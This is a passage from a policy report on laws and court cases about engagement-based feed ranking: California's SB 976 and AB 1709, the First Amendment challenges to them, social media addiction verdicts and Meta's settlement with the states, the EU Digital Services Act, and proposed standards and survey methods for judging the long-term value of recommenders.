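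Almost all the evidence on what happens after the first six months comes from companies' own publications, staff accounts or leaked documents. That includes the evidence on the recoveries after quality changes and on any link between survey-based ranking and long-term retention. Companies mostly publish changes they launched, and they seldom launch changes that reduce use, so their engineering posts will make reform look less damaging to use than it is. The leaks have the opposite bias, because employees and journalists had more reason to reveal cases where a company rejected a change to avoid losing use.

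## What does the law require of engagement ranking?

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires platforms to rank by what users would endorse on reflection. California restricts personalised feeds for children, the EU requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not profile the user, and an American jury has awarded damages over addictive design. These rules mostly limit how platforms use people's data and how long children can scroll, and do little to specify what a feed should rank by instead.

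### California's limits for children

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, describes such a feed as a personalised stream built from a user's past behaviour. The law turns off personalisation by default for minors and caps their default feed at one hour a day. By 2027, companies must also assess whether each user is a minor.

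This definition depends on what data a platform uses, not on what it ranks for. Suppose a platform used a 15-year-old's viewing history to predict which videos she would call worth her time the next morning, and ranked by that alone. It would need her parents' consent, just as it would if it ranked by predicted watch time. It would not need consent for a chronological feed, or for one that editors had ranked identically for everyone. SB 976 therefore restricts expert-informed ranking less than ranking by user endorsement, probably unintentionally.

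A newer California law, AB 1709, signed on 10 September 2026, goes further for children under 16. According to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, it bars personalised feeds and autoplay for this age group. Platforms must delete under-16s' accounts unless they offer them without these features. Rijo (2026) reports that platforms can be fined up to $50,000 for each child served such feeds, and that only the state can enforce the penalties.

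The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes (Newsroom America, 2026). On 4 November, Google, Meta and TikTok each sued to stop California from enforcing parts of the law against them. According to the Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), Google emphasises parents' right to choose, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the need to redesign its service for younger users.

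### Is a personalised feed speech?

The companies' main argument is that ranking posts is a form of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. If the government dictated what a newspaper editor put on the front page, it would be censoring the paper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform's content moderation choices can have the same protection.

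An industry group had already challenged SB 976, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Meta had to take part itself to contest how the feed restrictions applied to its services. Meta therefore sued, as it explained in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Google and TikTok also sued, and all three companies asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the restrictions while the cases continued.

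Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. He accepted that moderation can express a view, because a company that bans posts promoting self-harm is making a value judgement. But he described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that the person will watch them, not to express a view about cats.

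The argument works best for a feed ranked purely by predicted engagement, but few real feeds work that way. YouTube demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules, and Facebook chose its weights in 2018 partly to favour conversation over passive viewing. These decisions about what a feed should be like affect the same ranking score as the predictions. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was not dealing with feeds that respond "solely" to how users act online, so it left open how to treat feeds that combine such decisions with predicted engagement.

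California can reasonably answer this objection by saying that SB 976 lets a platform apply its own standards to every child's feed, and requires consent only when the platform uses the child's own history. But using someone's history does not necessarily make a recommendation mechanical. A librarian who chooses a novel for a child also relies on what that child has enjoyed before, and most people would say she was exercising judgement.

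If value judgements make ranking expressive, as Davila's distinction implies, a platform that ranks by experts' views of quality has a stronger free-speech claim than one that ranks by clicks. A law requiring expert-informed ranking would then be particularly hard to defend, because the state would be choosing which values to promote. A duty to rank by predicted survey answers might fare better, since those answers come from users. But the state would still be telling a company which prediction to use, which is a greater intrusion than forbidding one kind of feed.

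The August decision was about whether the companies were likely to win, so it did not settle the constitutional question. Meta then argued that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge turned the companies down again later that month. They took the matter to the Ninth Circuit in September. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeals court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

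The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group whose brief Davila cited, argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the November suits mostly repeat arguments that had already lost. The Ninth Circuit's view of SB 976 will probably strongly influence the outcome of the new cases too. But unlike SB 976, AB 1709 does not leave the decision about a personalised feed to parents, which makes Google's argument about parental choice stronger.

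Google challenges the limit on personalised feeds under both the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It challenges the limit on autoplay only under Section 230. Autoplay is harder to describe as editorial expression, because it changes when a video starts and not which video the platform has chosen. A court could therefore strike down the limit on personalised feeds and keep the one on autoplay.

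### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She won $6 million. Half was to compensate her and half was to punish the companies, according to *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents such plaintiffs. The firm describes the case as the first over social media addiction to reach an American jury.

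The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, arguing that the First Amendment and Section 230 protected them. She refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had caused the plaintiff's harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube.

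This separation of design from content allowed the case to get past Section 230, but it is hard to apply to ranking. A notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child whatever it is about. A ranking system works by choosing content, so its harm is hard to separate from the harm of what the child saw. One answer is that a system that keeps finding videos a child can't resist could keep the child awake even if every video were harmless. The reported findings concern the apps' design features as a group, so they do not show how much of the harm the jury blamed on ranking.

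Both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit refused to stop those in the federal courts. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said that Section 230 may be a defence to liability but does not make companies immune from being sued. It did not decide whether that defence would succeed. In late October, Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection, leaving Snap, which owns Snapchat, as the only defendant.

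The science behind these cases is disputed. Neither the World Health Organization's classification of diseases nor the main American psychiatric manual lists social media addiction as a disorder, although the WHO does list gaming disorder. The experiments on self-control described earlier suggest that many adults use social media more than they would like, but this does not necessarily mean they are addicted. A verdict about what happened to one woman also cannot establish how often the same thing happens to others. None of the ranking trials covered so far set out to study children, the group these laws protect.

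### New Mexico and the other states

A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), and a court there had issued an order against the company by early August. The state's case was largely about the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's apps and what the company had told the public about safety, so it bears less directly on engagement ranking than the Los Angeles case does.

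The largest case was settled before a jury could decide it. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the dangers, and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. About a week later, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states for $17 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Veiga later reported the figures cited earlier in this report, $18 billion and 48 states.

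The settlement deals mostly with time and notifications. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide the number of likes by default. It must also stop push notifications during school hours and strengthen its age checks. The judge made these terms binding on 26 August, and Meta has six months to change its products.

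WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* explains that Meta has to give young users the option of a feed that is not personalised. Teenagers who do nothing can presumably keep the usual ranking, and few people change such settings. The two-hour limit will affect many more of them, but it applies whether they are watching a chemistry lesson or a string of quarrels, and it does not restrict what the ranking shows them in the first two hours.

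### The European Union's approach

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers adults as well as children, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour).

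The law does not specify how the alternative should rank items, so it could rank them by date, popularity or editors' ratings. Most of the proposals for ranking by reflective preference would not qualify, because they use a person's history to predict what that person would endorse.

The law also does not require a feed without profiling to be the default, so a platform can comply while making that feed inconvenient to use. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over this. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the choice easy to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed.

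A chronological feed is a modest remedy even for people who find it, since the trials described earlier found no clear improvement in well-being when people switched. The right to refuse profiling can still be worth having for privacy, but it does little to help people find what they would value.

The Act's rules on risk could reach further. The largest platforms must assess whether their services, including their recommenders, seriously harm people's physical or mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might need to adapt the recommender as well as add effective breaks. A company can contest a preliminary view or offer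 changes, but a final decision against it can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest to recommending a different ranking target. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children explicitly say they want than to what their behaviour suggests, whereas the Californian laws only restrict the use of personal history. The guidelines are not binding, and children may not endorse their stated preferences on reflection.

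| Law or case | Ranking | Autoplay, notifications and time | Age checks | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 976 | Personalised feeds for minors only with parental consent | Default feed capped at one hour a day | Required by 2027 | Judge refused to block it in August; California defended it on appeal in October |
| AB 1709 | No personalised feeds for under-16s | No autoplay for under-16s | Required | Due to start on 1 January 2027; three companies sued in November |
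| Los Angeles verdict | No separate finding reported | Design features judged as a group | – | Trial judge upheld it in June; both companies have appealed |
| States' settlement with Meta | Optional non-personalised feed for young users | Two-hour daily limit, overnight lockout, no push notifications in school hours | Required | Binding since August; Meta has six months to make the changes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Option without profiling on the largest platforms | Part of the Commission's case against TikTok | Covered by guidelines on minors | Preliminary view against TikTok in February 2026 |

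### A duty to serve long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a more direct standard in 2025. It wants platforms to design their recommenders for "long-term user value", meaning people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Each platform could choose its own method, and the standard would not ban personalisation. A platform could meet it by predicting which videos a 15-year-old would call worth her time, but ranking those videos by predicted watch time would not be enough without other evidence that she valued them.

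The institute ranks the kinds of evidence a platform may use, and trusts data from users' own controls most. A platform without enough of this data can look at the accounts people choose to follow, survey a sample of users, or train a model on the survey answers to predict everyone else's. It could also ask a small group to deliberate at length about what the recommender's goals should be, then apply their conclusions more widely. Engagement alone is never sufficient, and any prediction of long-term value has to be based on wishes that users, or a representative sample of them, have expressed.

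The weakest item on this list is the accounts people follow, because a platform could influence whom they follow, as X's algorithm did, and then cite those choices as proof of what people want. Letting companies choose a method also makes enforcement difficult, because a company could run a survey, give the answers a tiny weight and claim to have complied. A regulator would therefore need to look at results as well as methods.

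The institute suggests one such result, that a meaningful number of users regret their time on a platform or say they have lost control of it. Outside surveys can detect this, and it probably means the design is failing those users. But a survey alone cannot show that ranking is responsible. Someone may regret an evening on Instagram because of the ranking, an argument with a friend, or an exam the next day.

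### How a regulator could check

Long-running comparison groups would help separate these causes. A platform would randomly assign some users to a different ranking for a year or more and let an outside body survey them and a matching group who kept the ordinary feed. The platform would have to tell the surveyors which group each person was in. Since arguments and exams should be about equally common in both groups, a lasting difference in regret would be due to the ranking.

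Large platforms could do this easily. If 30% of users regret much of their time, a regulator that wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points would need about 8,200 answers from each group. At a 2% response rate, it would have to contact about 410,000 people per group, or roughly one in 9,000 of Meta's daily users. A platform with a million users would have to contact most of them, so a regulator would do better to pay a smaller sample to respond.

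The choice of comparison matters more than the number of people surveyed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people with the ordinary feed report regret, against 31% with a chronological feed and 22% with a feed ranked by delayed survey answers. The company passes if the regulator compares its feed with the chronological one, even though ranking by delayed survey answers would have cut the share of people reporting regret by eight percentage points. Comparing each new version of the ranking only with last year's has a similar flaw, because a feed can improve slightly every year and still be poor.

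The regulator should also write the survey questions itself and keep surveying people who leave the platform. It should ask what people gained as well as what they regretted, because a feed too dull for anyone to open would pass a survey about regret alone.

Even a well-run comparison would miss changes that reach every group, such as the angrier posts that followed Facebook's 2018 reform. A regulator could detect these only by varying the ranking between whole regions or countries, so that most people posting and reading in each place had the same ranking. That would be a much larger intervention, and in the United States it would probably face the same free-speech objection as SB 976.
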